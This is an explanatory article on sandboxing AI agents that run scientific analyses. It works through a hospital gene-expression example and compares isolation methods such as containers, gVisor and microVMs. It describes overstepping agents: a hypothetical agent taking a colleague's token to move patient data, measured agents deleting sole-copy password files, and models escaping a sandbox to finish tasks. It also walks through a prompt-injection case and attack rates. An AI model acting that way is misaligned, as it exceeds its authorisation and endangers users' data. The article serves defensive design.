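# Sandboxes for AI agents that run scientific software: isolating tools, data and packages

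## What an agent's execution environment contains and what it must protect

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. To analyse research data, some agents write a short program in R or Python, which other software runs, then read the output and decide what to run next. The code's execution environment is the machine it runs on, together with the files, installed software and network access available there. A sandbox is an execution environment with enforced limits on the files, programs and network addresses that the code can reach. Sandboxes range from operating-system restrictions on a single program to whole virtual machines. Scientific analysis is hard to sandbox with any of these methods because it often combines confidential data, specialised software from many authors and a need for internet access.

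### How an agent runs code

A language model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, turns that text into action. A program on the user's computer assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the servers where the model runs. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the program to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The program carries out the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one user request, until the model returns a message without a tool call.

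The work happens on the model's servers, in the program that runs the loop, which developers call the harness, and on the machine that executes the code. The harness usually does more than pass messages. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists step limits, cost ceilings, time-outs and points where a person must approve an action.

A sandbox restricts only what happens on the machine that executes the code, and sometimes only part of that. In Codex, as Bolin notes, the sandbox covers the built-in tool for running shell commands. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. Even if an agent's shell is tightly confined, the agent can still do anything to a database that an unconfined connector allows.

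The harness and the model's code can also share a machine, which is convenient but risky. Anthropic first built its hosted agent service with everything in one container, a group of programs with its own view of files and network. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that code written by the model ran next to access tokens, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the sandbox through a function that takes a name and an input and returns a string, and code in the sandbox cannot reach the tokens. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends the same split, with approvals, billing and audit logs in the harness, and files, commands and narrowly limited credentials in the sandbox.

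Customers can often choose where the sandbox runs. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes sandboxes that run in Anthropic's cloud or on the customer's own infrastructure. If a hospital chooses its own infrastructure, its files stay there, but the loop still sends the output of each tool call to the model's servers. If the code prints the first ten rows of a patient table, those rows leave the hospital's infrastructure without breaking any rule of the sandbox. The hospital can avoid this only by also running the model itself.

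### The gene-expression example

Suppose a researcher at a hospital asks an agent which genes differ in activity between patients who responded to a drug and patients who did not. The hospital has sequenced RNA, the molecule that cells copy from active genes, in a tissue sample from each patient. A common tool for the comparison is Love, Anders and Huber's *DESeq2*, a package (published software that others can install by name) for the statistical language R. The package's guide describes the input as a table that gives, for each sample, the number of sequence fragments assigned to each gene. The analysis tests whether a gene's counts differ systematically between the groups, relative to how much they vary within each group.

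The agent's environment has R but lacks DESeq2. To answer the question the agent must:

- read the count table, and a second file that records which patient belongs to which group;
- write a table of results, a few plots, its own scripts and some temporary files;
- install DESeq2 and everything that DESeq2 needs;
- contact the package registries, the public services from which R downloads packages.

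Installing DESeq2 takes two short commands, one to fetch an installer from R's general registry and one to fetch the package from Bioconductor, a registry for biological software that held 2,418 software packages in its April release (Bioconductor, 2026). But Love and colleagues list four packages that DESeq2 depends on directly and ten more that it imports, and most of those have requirements of their own. The download page has ready-built versions only for Windows and macOS, so a Linux sandbox that uses the same page needs a compiler to build DESeq2 from source. Each Bioconductor release also goes with a particular version of R, so an environment with an older R must use an older DESeq2.

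The sandbox must protect the installed software, the data and the host, which is the computer it runs on. Installing a new package can change software that is already there. For example, DESeq2 requires version 3.4.0 or later of the plotting package ggplot2. If the environment has an earlier version, the installer replaces it, which could affect another project that relied on the old behaviour. The data must be protected against both alteration and disclosure, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the other. The host is at risk because packages from a registry are other people's code, and that code runs on the host.

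Other users need protection wherever several people's sandboxes share hardware. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, for code that runs inside its chat product, the company mainly wanted to protect its own infrastructure from agents and to protect customers from one another. Finally, any outside system that the environment can reach is at risk, which might include the hospital's records database if a configuration file contains its password. The general rule, given in OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, is that code an agent writes can use the files, credentials and network available to its environment. A list of what the environment contains therefore also shows what a bad run could damage or leak.

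### Side effects

A side effect is any lasting change that running code makes beyond returning its result. Saving a file or upgrading the R package ggplot2 has side effects, while computing an average does not. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. An action is reversible if a second action can restore the exact previous state, as deleting a newly created file does. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further action can lead to an acceptable state, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email or cancelling a ticket for a fee. It is irreversible if no further action can lead to an acceptable state, or if doing so would take prohibitive effort or expense. The paper's example is deleting unique data without a backup.

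In the hospital, creating a new results file is reversible. An upgrade that breaks a colleague's project is recoverable, but someone must find and reinstall the old versions and rerun whatever the colleague produced in the meantime. Deleting the only copy of the count table is irreversible, and so is sending it to a stranger. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an unwanted action that is irreversible or takes work to undo, no planning method can avoid the resulting loss or work. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice because a better model cannot make an action easier to undo after the fact, while a change to the tools or the environment can.

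Zhai and colleagues assign a class to each tool, but a tool that runs any R command belongs to every class at once. The class has to be assigned to each command instead, and even then it depends on the circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or person acting already has the authority to write that state back, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Overwriting the count table is thus reversible if the agent saved a copy, but the agent cannot undo the change alone if only the hospital's IT department can write to that storage. If a partner laboratory has already downloaded the altered table, restoring the file does not fully undo the change.

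A user may also assume a record exists when it does not. Many sandboxes can save a snapshot of their files to return to later, but snapshots in OpenAI's toolkit skip remote storage that the user has attached to the sandbox. A count table kept there would not be saved. Research on agents has paid little attention to returning to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

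Reading can also do harm. Zhai and colleagues class fetching a web page as an action that changes nothing, but a web address can carry data out, and disclosure is permanent. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs against different approval rules. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have held 18 of those actions for approval. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks, once the agent had read data, would have held all 29, while adding nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The recordings all come from one fairly old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay cannot show what an agent would have tried after a refusal. Still, the second rule caught the other 11 actions because of how it treated web requests, which is a strong reason to count network access among the dangerous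 permissions even for an agent that only reads.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by who starts them: a user who misuses the agent, a model that misbehaves, or an outside attacker. Its category of model misbehaviour covers both a model that misunderstands what it is doing and one that understands the task well but goes too far to finish it. These two failures call for different remedies.

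In the hospital, an agent might drop genes with very low counts, a routine step, and save the shortened table over the original file. The best defence is to make the count table read-only. The write then fails, the error message returns to the model, and the model picks another file name. For folders the agent has to write to, a snapshot taken beforehand preserves the original files. Neither measure requires anyone to predict which mistake the model will make. They don't prevent mistakes in the analysis itself, such as swapped group labels, which produce a wrong answer without an error message.

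One form of hostile input is a malicious package, which is ordinary malware. R can run a package's scripts while installing it, so a package with a name one letter away from DESeq2 could copy the patient data before the agent calls any of its functions. Making the files read-only doesn't prevent this, because copying requires only read access. Controlling where packages come from helps, for example by using a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores packages so that sandboxes need not contact a public registry. An institution can restrict the mirror to versions it has checked.

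Prompt injection instead targets the model, through instructions hidden in data or web pages that an agent reads and then follows. A free-text column in the hospital's patient file might contain an instruction to upload the counts to some address for validation. This works because the loop places tool output in the same prompt as the researcher's request, and the model has to work out which text to obey. Anthropic points out that checking a package's source code and pinning its version guard against malicious code but not malicious instructions, since a legitimate package can load a text file that contains them.

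Training reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. On a benchmark of such attacks, Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7, and 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Those rates are good for a chatbot but too high if training is the only protection for patient records. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* advises developers to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection and data theft, and to keep credentials away from code that the model writes. An allowlist, which limits the network addresses that the code may contact, adds a second barrier. If it contains only the package mirror, the sandbox blocks a direct upload to the attacker's server even when the model follows the malicious instruction.

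The remaining source of harm is an agent that oversteps its task without being attacked or misunderstanding the request. Say the installation of DESeq2 fails because the sandbox blocks the registry. A cautious agent reports the problem. Another might search the disk, find a colleague's access token and use it to copy the patient data to a server that has the package, where it completes the analysis correctly. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an action overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive location. In one of the paper's tests, a user asked for a folder of five files to be tidied, and three of the four agent products tested deleted an old file that held the only copy of some production passwords, along with the rubbish. Agents have also erased live company databases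 in real use.

Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Qu and colleagues found that the software around the model affected how often agents overstepped more than the model did. OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, against 5.4–27.7% for three more permissive products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product that ran it. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Both projects select scenarios that give agents an opportunity to overstep, and *SNARE* adjusts them further to provoke the behaviour, so the rates don't represent everyday work and are less informative than the comparison between products.

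Clear instructions help prevent overreach. When the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped in the paired scenarios. When Qu and colleagues removed only that passage, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. The same instructions would be useless against a malicious package, because the prompt has no effect on the package's code. Nor can anyone list every boundary in advance. Anthropic says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, and that its own models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Better models may therefore cause less harm through mistakes but as much or more through overreach. For the hospital, that means keeping the colleague's token where the agent's code cannot read it, and giving the agent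 a permitted way to ask for DESeq2 when the installation fails.

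## Isolation methods available before language-model agents, to 2022

Most of the methods that now confine agents' code are older than the agents. Browser makers, cloud companies and computing centres built them to run web pages, customers' programs and researchers' jobs without having to trust that code. The methods are easiest to compare by following one request through each, such as the hospital researcher's R script opening the count table, counts.csv.

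To open a file on an unrestricted computer, R makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles programs' requests for files, memory and network access. The kernel looks up the path R supplied, checks whether the user who started R may read the file, and returns a number called a file descriptor, which R uses for all later reads. Because the kernel checks the user's permissions and not the program's, agent-written code running under a researcher's account can open any file the researcher can. Isolation methods change one or more of these steps. They can make the kernel refuse the call, make the path lead to a different location, or have a different kernel handle the call.

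### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox is a set of operating-system rules that restrict a program and everything it starts. Apple's version, Seatbelt, dates from Mac OS X Leopard in 2007. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, uses Seatbelt, and its *OSX Sandboxing Design* explains that a program calls a single function and the restrictions apply from that moment. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* describes policies that deny everything by default and then list exceptions. If no exception covers counts.csv, the kernel returns an error when R tries to open it. A file that R opened before the policy took effect stays usable, so whatever launches the agent's code must not leave a sensitive file open. Apple's sandbox-exec command applies a policy to any program and can restrict files by path and network connections by host and port, but jmmv.dev (2019) noted that it had already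 been deprecated for at least two versions of macOS.

Seccomp, one of several Linux isolation mechanisms, runs a small filter program on each system call before the kernel carries it out. The filter can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. When a program asks to open a file, the filter receives only the memory address of the path and cannot read the path itself. This restriction is deliberate, because a program could otherwise pass the check with a harmless path and swap in another before the kernel used it. A filter therefore cannot let R open counts.csv while blocking the file next to it. It can block R from opening any file, but then R would not start. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." Filters are useful for reducing how much of the kernel hostile code can attack.

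Bubblewrap, a command-line tool that the Linux application system Flatpak uses, gives a program a new, empty file system and adds only the folders specified in its options, read-only if desired. If the options include the folder that contains R but not the data folder, the kernel reports that counts.csv does not exist. Another option removes network access. According to Bubblewrap's guide, the level of protection depends entirely on the options, and anything added to the sandbox might offer a way out. For example, adding the socket that desktop programs use to send each other messages can let the confined program start commands outside the sandbox.

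*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes a mechanism added in Linux 5.13 in 2021 that lets an ordinary program restrict itself without an administrator's help. The program sets rules that name folders and the actions allowed in them. Any programs it starts inherit these rules, and none of them can remove a rule. If the data folder is read-only under these rules, R can open counts.csv for reading, but the kernel blocks it from opening the file for writing.

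Landlock's protection depends heavily on the kernel version. Its first two versions could not forbid truncation, so on those kernels a program barred from writing to counts.csv can still cut it to zero length. Salaün advises developers to enforce whatever restrictions the kernel supports, and his sample code continues unrestricted if the kernel has no Landlock. That is reasonable for a desktop application, for which some protection is better than none, but a hospital would rather the agent refused to start. Landlock's network rules also cover only TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, and they list port numbers instead of addresses. A rule that lets R fetch packages from the hospital's mirror over HTTPS therefore lets it contact any other HTTPS server.

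The guarantee of a process sandbox is therefore conditional. The code cannot open counts.csv if the kernel has no exploitable flaw, the policy does not grant access to the data folder, the program holds no file opened earlier, and nothing the policy allows provides another route to the file.

### Containers

Containers use many of the same kernel features but package them with a complete set of installed software. Docker, which made containers popular after 2013, relies particularly on namespaces and control groups. Namespaces give a container its own view of files and the network, and hide programs running outside it. Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container may use. Docker's security guide traces namespaces to Linux versions up to July 2008 and control groups to work that began in 2006. Control groups stop a runaway analysis from exhausting the machine,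 but they don't prevent one container from reading another's data.

A container starts from an image, a stored file system with software already in it. The image consists of read-only layers, and the container adds a writable layer on top. When R loads ggplot2, the kernel looks for the files in the top layer and then in the layers below. If the agent upgrades ggplot2, the new version goes into the writable layer and the image doesn't change. Deleting the container undoes the upgrade, and a colleague who starts another container from the same image gets the old version. This helps prevent one project's installation from breaking another's.

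For the count table, the researcher usually mounts the data folder instead, which makes the host's own files appear at a path inside the container. When R opens /data/counts.csv, the kernel opens the original file on the host's disk. If the agent overwrites that file, the original changes, and deleting the container doesn't restore the old version. To prevent this, the researcher has to mount the folder read-only.

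By default, a root user (the administrator account on Linux) inside a Docker container is still root to the kernel, although Docker removes many of its powers, such as loading kernel modules. An optional setting maps root to an ordinary user outside the container. Docker also applies a default seccomp filter that blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls, which it calls "moderately protective". Code in the container cannot open counts.csv if the kernel and container software have no exploitable flaw, the container has no extra powers, and the data folder is not mounted. Docker names the default powers and mounts as a main risk because they may provide incomplete isolation even without a kernel flaw.

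### Apptainer on shared clusters

Docker is poorly suited to scientific clusters, where hundreds of researchers log in to the same machines. It starts containers through a background service that runs as root, and anyone who can send commands to that service can start a container with the host's entire disk mounted and writable. Docker therefore advises administrators to let only trusted users control the service. Letting every researcher on a cluster control it would give each of them access to everyone else's data.

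Singularity, which began at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in 2015 and was renamed Apptainer in 2021, runs containers without a background service. A researcher starts a container like any other program and keeps the same user identity and file permissions inside it. The image is a single read-only file, so researchers can keep it on shared storage, archive it with a published paper, or move it to another cluster. A command-line option makes the host's graphics driver available inside the container. Cluster operators adopted Apptainer because it let researchers control their own software without administrator rights on the machine.

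By default, Apptainer mounts the user's home folder, the current folder and the temporary folder. R therefore opens /home/ana/counts.csv at its usual path, and the kernel checks Ana's permissions as usual. This is convenient for reproducibility because R and DESeq2 come from the image and stay fixed for years, while Ana's scripts still find the data in the same place. However, Python in the image may load packages that Ana once installed in her home folder, which can make results harder to reproduce.

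These defaults contain an agent poorly. Ana's home folder also holds her login keys, access tokens and other projects, and the container shares the host's network. Ordinary file permissions protect the other researchers from Ana's agent but not Ana herself. The option "--containall" substitutes an empty home folder, so Ana has to mount the data folder explicitly, but it leaves the network open. If she also cuts off the network, the agent's code can reach only the image and the folders she named, unless the kernel or Apptainer has an exploitable flaw. Few clusters require either step, because administrators chose Apptainer to protect the cluster from users rather than to protect users from their own programs.

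### gVisor

In every method so far, the host's kernel handles the program's system calls directly. gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the program and the host's. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors. When R tries to open counts.csv, gVisor intercepts the system call and passes it to the Sentry. If the file exists only inside the sandbox, the Sentry can usually handle the call without the host. The gVisor project says the Sentry cannot open files on the host's disk itself, so it sends those requests to another program, the Gofer. The Gofer opens the file if the configuration exposes it and can pass the open file descriptor back, according to gVisor's *Resource Model*. Later reads go from R to the Sentry, then to the host's kernel.

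Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, found that the version of gVisor they studied offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls while using only 55 host calls. Those 55 did not include the calls that open files and network sockets, both common routes of attack. To break out, an attacker has to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code. Code in the sandbox can therefore reach only the files and network that the configuration exposes, unless the Sentry and the host's kernel both have exploitable flaws, the container software fails to start gVisor, or the processor leaks data. According to gVisor's security guide, which lists these exceptions, an attacker who takes over a program inside the sandbox still gets everything the sandbox may use.

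Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long through the Sentry as in an ordinary container. Opening and closing a file on the host took 216 times as long, 518 microseconds instead of 2.4. That delay is unnoticeable for a single file such as counts.csv, but loading scientific software can involve thousands of files, and opening and closing 20,000 of them would take about ten seconds. Most of the nine popular Python packages the team timed took two to four times as long to load from the host's files, and the numerical library NumPy and the plotting library Matplotlib were among the slowest. Keeping the packages in the Sentry's own in-memory file system cut loading times by 40–70%.

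Calculation runs directly on the processor, so gVisor does not slow it down. gVisor's *Performance Guide* gives data processing and machine learning as examples of work with little overhead. Fitting DESeq2's statistical model should run at nearly full speed once R has loaded the package. The measurements from 2019 are also out of date as absolute numbers, because gVisor has since replaced its default method of intercepting calls. In an article that gVisor (2021) published, engineers at the Chinese payments company Ant reported less than 1% overhead for 70% of their applications and less than 3% for another 25%, after considerable tuning. A laboratory that installs packages all day would probably see more overhead than a payments company.

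### MicroVMs and WebAssembly

A virtual machine goes further by running a complete guest kernel behind a barrier that the processor enforces. Older virtual machines started slowly and used a lot of memory. Firecracker is a program for running microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly for a single workload. Brooker (2020), in *Firecracker*, reports that Amazon announced the program in 2018 for services that run many customers' code on the same hardware. Amazon Web Services (2019) gave a launch time under 125 milliseconds, up to 150 launches per second on one host, and a memory footprint below 5 MB per microVM. The guest kernel and R need additional memory.

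In a microVM, R's request to open counts.csv goes to the guest kernel, which looks up the path on a virtual disk. The guest then requests blocks of that disk, and Firecracker reads them from a file on the host. The host kernel never receives a request to open counts.csv, so the researcher cannot just mount a host folder in Firecracker. Someone must copy the table onto the virtual disk or send it over the network, then copy the results out. This is inconvenient with large data sets, but the agent works on a copy and cannot damage the original.

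Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) contrasts Firecracker's microVMs with containers, which give code direct access to part of the host's kernel. Even code that takes over a microVM's guest kernel can't reach anything on the host, provided that the processor's virtualisation, the host kernel's support for it and Firecracker have no exploitable flaw, and that the operator has attached no other disks or networks. As with gVisor, leaks through the shared processor need separate countermeasures.

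WebAssembly, which the main browsers adopted in 2017, gives programs no system calls. A developer compiles a program to a portable set of instructions that can touch only its own block of memory and call only the functions that the surrounding software supplies. A version of R compiled this way calls one of those functions to open counts.csv, and the function typically looks in a small in-memory file system where the browser has placed a copy. If the software that runs the instructions has no flaw and the supplied functions expose nothing more, the code cannot reach any other file. But to run DESeq2, which is partly written in C++, somebody has to recompile the C++ code and everything it depends on for WebAssembly. The usual form of WebAssembly also limits a program to 4 GB of memory, less than many biological data sets need.

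The table sets the methods side by side. Apptainer belongs with containers, although its defaults expose more of the user's files.

| Method | Shared with the host | Flaw that defeats the boundary | Start-up time | Added memory | Graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, and any files the policy allows | One in the kernel or the policy | Little beyond the program's own | Very little | Through the host's driver, if the policy allows |
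| Container | Kernel and mounted folders | One in the kernel or the container software | 1.0 s to create and remove with Docker (Young and colleagues) | No second kernel | Through the host's driver |
| gVisor | Mounted folders, and the host's kernel through a narrow set of calls | One in the Sentry together with one in the host's kernel | 1.1–1.2 s in the same test | 15 MB by design | Supported Nvidia cards, through the host's driver |
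| Firecracker microVM | Processor, and the virtual disk and network | One in Firecracker or the host's virtualisation | Under 125 ms (Amazon Web Services) | Under 5 MB, plus the guest kernel | None in the original design |
| WebAssembly | The functions that the surrounding software supplies | One in that software | Depends on program size | The program's own, usually up to 4 GB | Limited, through the browser |

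The start-up times don't show that microVMs start faster than containers, because the tests measured different things. Young and colleagues timed the creation and removal of a container through Docker, and Docker itself causes most of the delay in such tests. Amazon timed only the launch of a microVM.

### Published flaws

All of these guarantees depend on components having no exploitable flaws, and researchers keep finding such flaws. In July 2025 Nvidia fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics cards, that could let a malicious image take control of the host. In August, Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Desktop, its product for personal computers, that let a container send commands to the Docker service and, on Windows, read and change the user's files. In November the maintainers of runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers,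 fixed three flaws that could let a malicious container escape to the host.

Process sandboxes have also had flaws. One in Bubblewrap, fixed in 2016, let a local user gain higher privileges on systems where the tool ran with elevated rights. Landlock's March 2026 documentation lists an error, since fixed, that let a confined program widen its own access to files.

Graphics cards are hard to isolate, and much scientific work needs them. Their drivers are large programs that run inside the host's kernel, and containers that use a card talk to its driver directly. Nvidia's October 2025 update fixed flaws in its Linux driver that could give a local program higher privileges. gVisor supports Nvidia cards, and Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agents and their language models in gVisor on a machine with eight cards. But gVisor has to forward permitted requests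 to the host's driver, so sandboxed code may be able to reach a flaw in it. Some other microVM programs can give a whole card to the guest, which then runs the driver in its own kernel. A driver flaw there endangers the guest first, but nobody else can use the card while the guest has it.

### The dispute over containers

Those who reject containers for untrusted code object to the size of the shared kernel. gVisor's developers describe a program confined only by kernel features as "only one system call away from host compromise". Tight filters help, but someone has to fit them to each program, and a filter that suits every program must allow most of the kernel's functions. Fitting filters is especially hard in scientific environments because nobody knows in advance which packages an agent will run. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) also rejects shared-kernel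 containers for code that agents write. The paper recommends gVisor or Kata Containers, which runs each container or group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine. Its argument is based only on analysis and includes no measurements of attacks or costs.

Docker replies that its containers are "by default, quite secure", especially when the programs inside run without root privileges. Defenders can add that millions of programs already work in containers, whereas a reimplemented kernel will lack something that one of them needs. The best evidence on compatibility comes from *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026). Tencent, a Chinese technology company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents on real software projects.

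Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 test cases from ten collections both in an ordinary container and under gVisor. They discarded differences due to random variation. Coding agents then compared logs and source code to find the cause of failures that occurred only under gVisor, and engineers reviewed the proposed explanations and fixes. Before repairs, 86.78% of cases passed in ordinary containers and 85.18% under gVisor. After the team repaired gVisor, its pass rate rose to 86.91%.

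Some failures came from missing functions. gVisor lacked a system call for copying part of a file, and it omitted small system files that some Python libraries read. Other failures came from functions that behaved slightly differently from their Linux equivalents. One such error made tmux, a terminal program that many agents use, take up 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Tests do not catch this kind of error, and a laboratory would notice only a slow machine or a large bill. A few repairs resolved many of the failures, because most came from a small number of projects. Tencent has contributed more than ten fixes to gVisor, so other users benefit too.

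Many failures that appeared to be gVisor's fault had other causes. A build of the mail program Thunderbird for Android often failed under gVisor because one part of the build deleted a folder while another was writing to it. It also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. gVisor's slower system calls only made this collision more likely. About 13% of all cases failed without gVisor, so anyone who tests a sandbox without also running the same cases outside it will blame it for many failures it didn't cause.

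Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing ordinary containers causes almost no loss of correctness. That seems right for their own workload, though the nearly equal totals combine differences that partly cancel out. After the repairs, gVisor did three percentage points better than ordinary containers on a collection of 1,632 cases and almost one point worse on another with 7,046. All 89 tasks in a set of terminal tasks passed in ordinary containers, but two still failed in gVisor. The account also leaves out graphics cards, and the build tools it lists do not include R's. A research group should expect a failure rate of a percent or two at first, concentrated in a few packages that may include the one it needs most.

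Tencent preferred gVisor to microVMs because gVisor runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, while microVMs, according to Tencent, need a physical server. Some providers allow virtual machines inside virtual machines, but they usually run more slowly. The choice therefore depends partly on what hardware an institution can get.

The value of a stronger boundary depends on who shares the machine. A cloud company that runs strangers' code side by side has good reason to add a second kernel, because one escape exposes every customer on the host. The benefit is much smaller for a researcher alone on a dedicated machine with one data set. The agent can delete or leak the mounted count table as easily from inside a microVM as from inside a container, if the settings allow it. gVisor's developers make a similar point about a trusted database, where an attacker has no need to break out because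 the valuable data is already inside the sandbox. On the researcher's machine, read-only mounts and a restricted network will usually protect the data better than changing the kernel.

Operators no longer have to build their systems around a single isolation method. Kubernetes, the standard open-source system for running containers on many machines, has a project called *Agent Sandbox* for running code that agents write. It gives developers one interface for creating a sandbox and running commands in it, and lets the operator choose gVisor, Kata Containers or another isolation method. Each sandbox is a single long-lived unit with its own identity and files, which suits an analysis that continues over many tool calls. The project can also keep a pool of sandboxes already started, so that users don't have to wait for a slow launch. In Podala Narasimha's example configuration, one line selects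 gVisor. A laboratory that changes that line still needs to rerun its own analyses under both settings, as Tencent did, before it can rely on the results.

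## The first hosted notebooks and laboratory agents, 2023 to 2024

In March 2023, OpenAI began giving some ChatGPT users a sandbox in which the model could run Python code it wrote. In April, two chemistry agents followed that could also operate laboratory equipment. Newer systems have overtaken all three, but developers still combine the two approaches these systems established, which let a model act by writing code or by calling fixed functions.

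### Code Interpreter

OpenAI's original announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, describes a Python interpreter behind a firewall, with some temporary disk space. It ran as a notebook session, a process that keeps variables in memory between steps, so the model could load a table in one step and plot it in the next. The session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit. Users uploaded their files and downloaded the results. OpenAI capped the resources of each session and blocked the code from accessing the internet.

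The main purpose of these restrictions was to prevent unintended side effects in the outside world. OpenAI acknowledged that the lack of internet access made the sandbox less useful, but called it "the right initial tradeoff". The same announcement introduced plugins for contacting outside services. Companies such as Expedia published a description of the requests their service would accept, and ChatGPT could make only those requests. The model could therefore write arbitrary code only for the offline sandbox.

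This design gave the hospital researcher in the earlier example a lot of protection without requiring any effort. As in a microVM, the agent had only a copy of the count table, and a malicious package that read the copy had no network connection to send it out. OpenAI still had the data, because the researcher had uploaded the table to its servers.

Code Interpreter suited analyses that fit into one conversation, with small files, common software and results that the user collected promptly, but it was a poor fit for much scientific work. The session had only the packages that OpenAI had installed. The programmer Simon Willison's *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua* describes a workaround from 2023 in which users could download a package's files from the public registry and upload them to the chat. ChatGPT then installed the package for that chat only. A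 package with many requirements could take many uploads, and the user had to repeat them in the next conversation. DESeq2 was harder still to run, because it needs R and the notebook ran Python.

The newsletter Latent Space reported a 100 MB limit on uploads and downloads. A table of gene counts fits easily within that limit, but the raw sequencing files behind it are often several gigabytes per patient. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, a June 2024 look inside the sandbox, found two processors and only 1 GB of memory. It also found a note from OpenAI telling users to expect to be able to see and modify files, because each user had a separate system. OpenAI was relying on the boundary around the sandbox, apparently gVisor, and had little reason to restrict what users did inside it.

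When a session expired, its variables and files disappeared. A researcher who went to a meeting after an hour of cleaning data and fitting a model might have to upload everything and start again.

OpenAI has since removed some of these limits. Its current developer guide, *Code Interpreter*, describes a virtual machine with 1 to 64 GB of memory. According to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, a session costs $0.03 for the smallest size and $1.92 for the largest. The machine still expires after 20 minutes without use, and its contents are permanently lost.

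ChatGPT itself changed more unevenly. Willison (2026) found in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* that the model could now run shell commands and programs in ten more languages, although he did not try R. It could also install packages through an internal server, although its code still had no direct internet access. A separate tool could download a file into the sandbox, but only from an address that had already appeared in the conversation. This makes it harder for a prompt injection to leak data by writing it into a new web address. By August, package installation in ordinary chats seemed to have stopped working again.

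OpenAI has also reversed the default for network access in the hosted sandboxes it now offers for agents, where code can contact the internet unless the developer blocks it or supplies an allowlist of up to 100 hosts. Developers can also name packages to install before the agent starts, and files in an output folder remain available after the sandbox expires. These features solve most of the problems of 2023, but a developer who keeps the network default loses the protection against leaks that the first design provided. The data-analysis notebook in ChatGPT still cannot make web requests, according to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*. ChatGPT Work, a separate product for subscribers that OpenAI announced in July 2026, runs code with internet access.

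### Coscientist and ChemCrow

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system developed at Carnegie Mellon University that let OpenAI's GPT-4 use four commands. GOOGLE searched the web, and DOCUMENTATION searched equipment manuals. PYTHON ran calculations in an isolated Docker container to protect the user's computer. EXPERIMENT ran code on a laboratory instrument or, if none was connected, gave a person the procedure to follow.

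Any error message went back to the model, which could then revise its code. The preprint *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) gives an example in which the model tried to use SymPy, a Python package for symbolic mathematics that the container lacked. The model rewrote the calculation in plain Python, got no output because the code didn't print the result, and then fixed that too. Rewriting a calculation this way works well when the missing package does something simple. An agent that tried to rewrite DESeq2 from memory could easily produce a slightly different statistical method that ran without errors.

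The same loop worked with a liquid handler, a robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between small wells. The researchers asked Coscientist to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. The model looked up the conditions, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. It used the wrong name for a command controlling a heating and shaking module, which was released after GPT-4's training data ended. It then searched the manual and corrected the name. The program ran, and chemical analysis found both intended products. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

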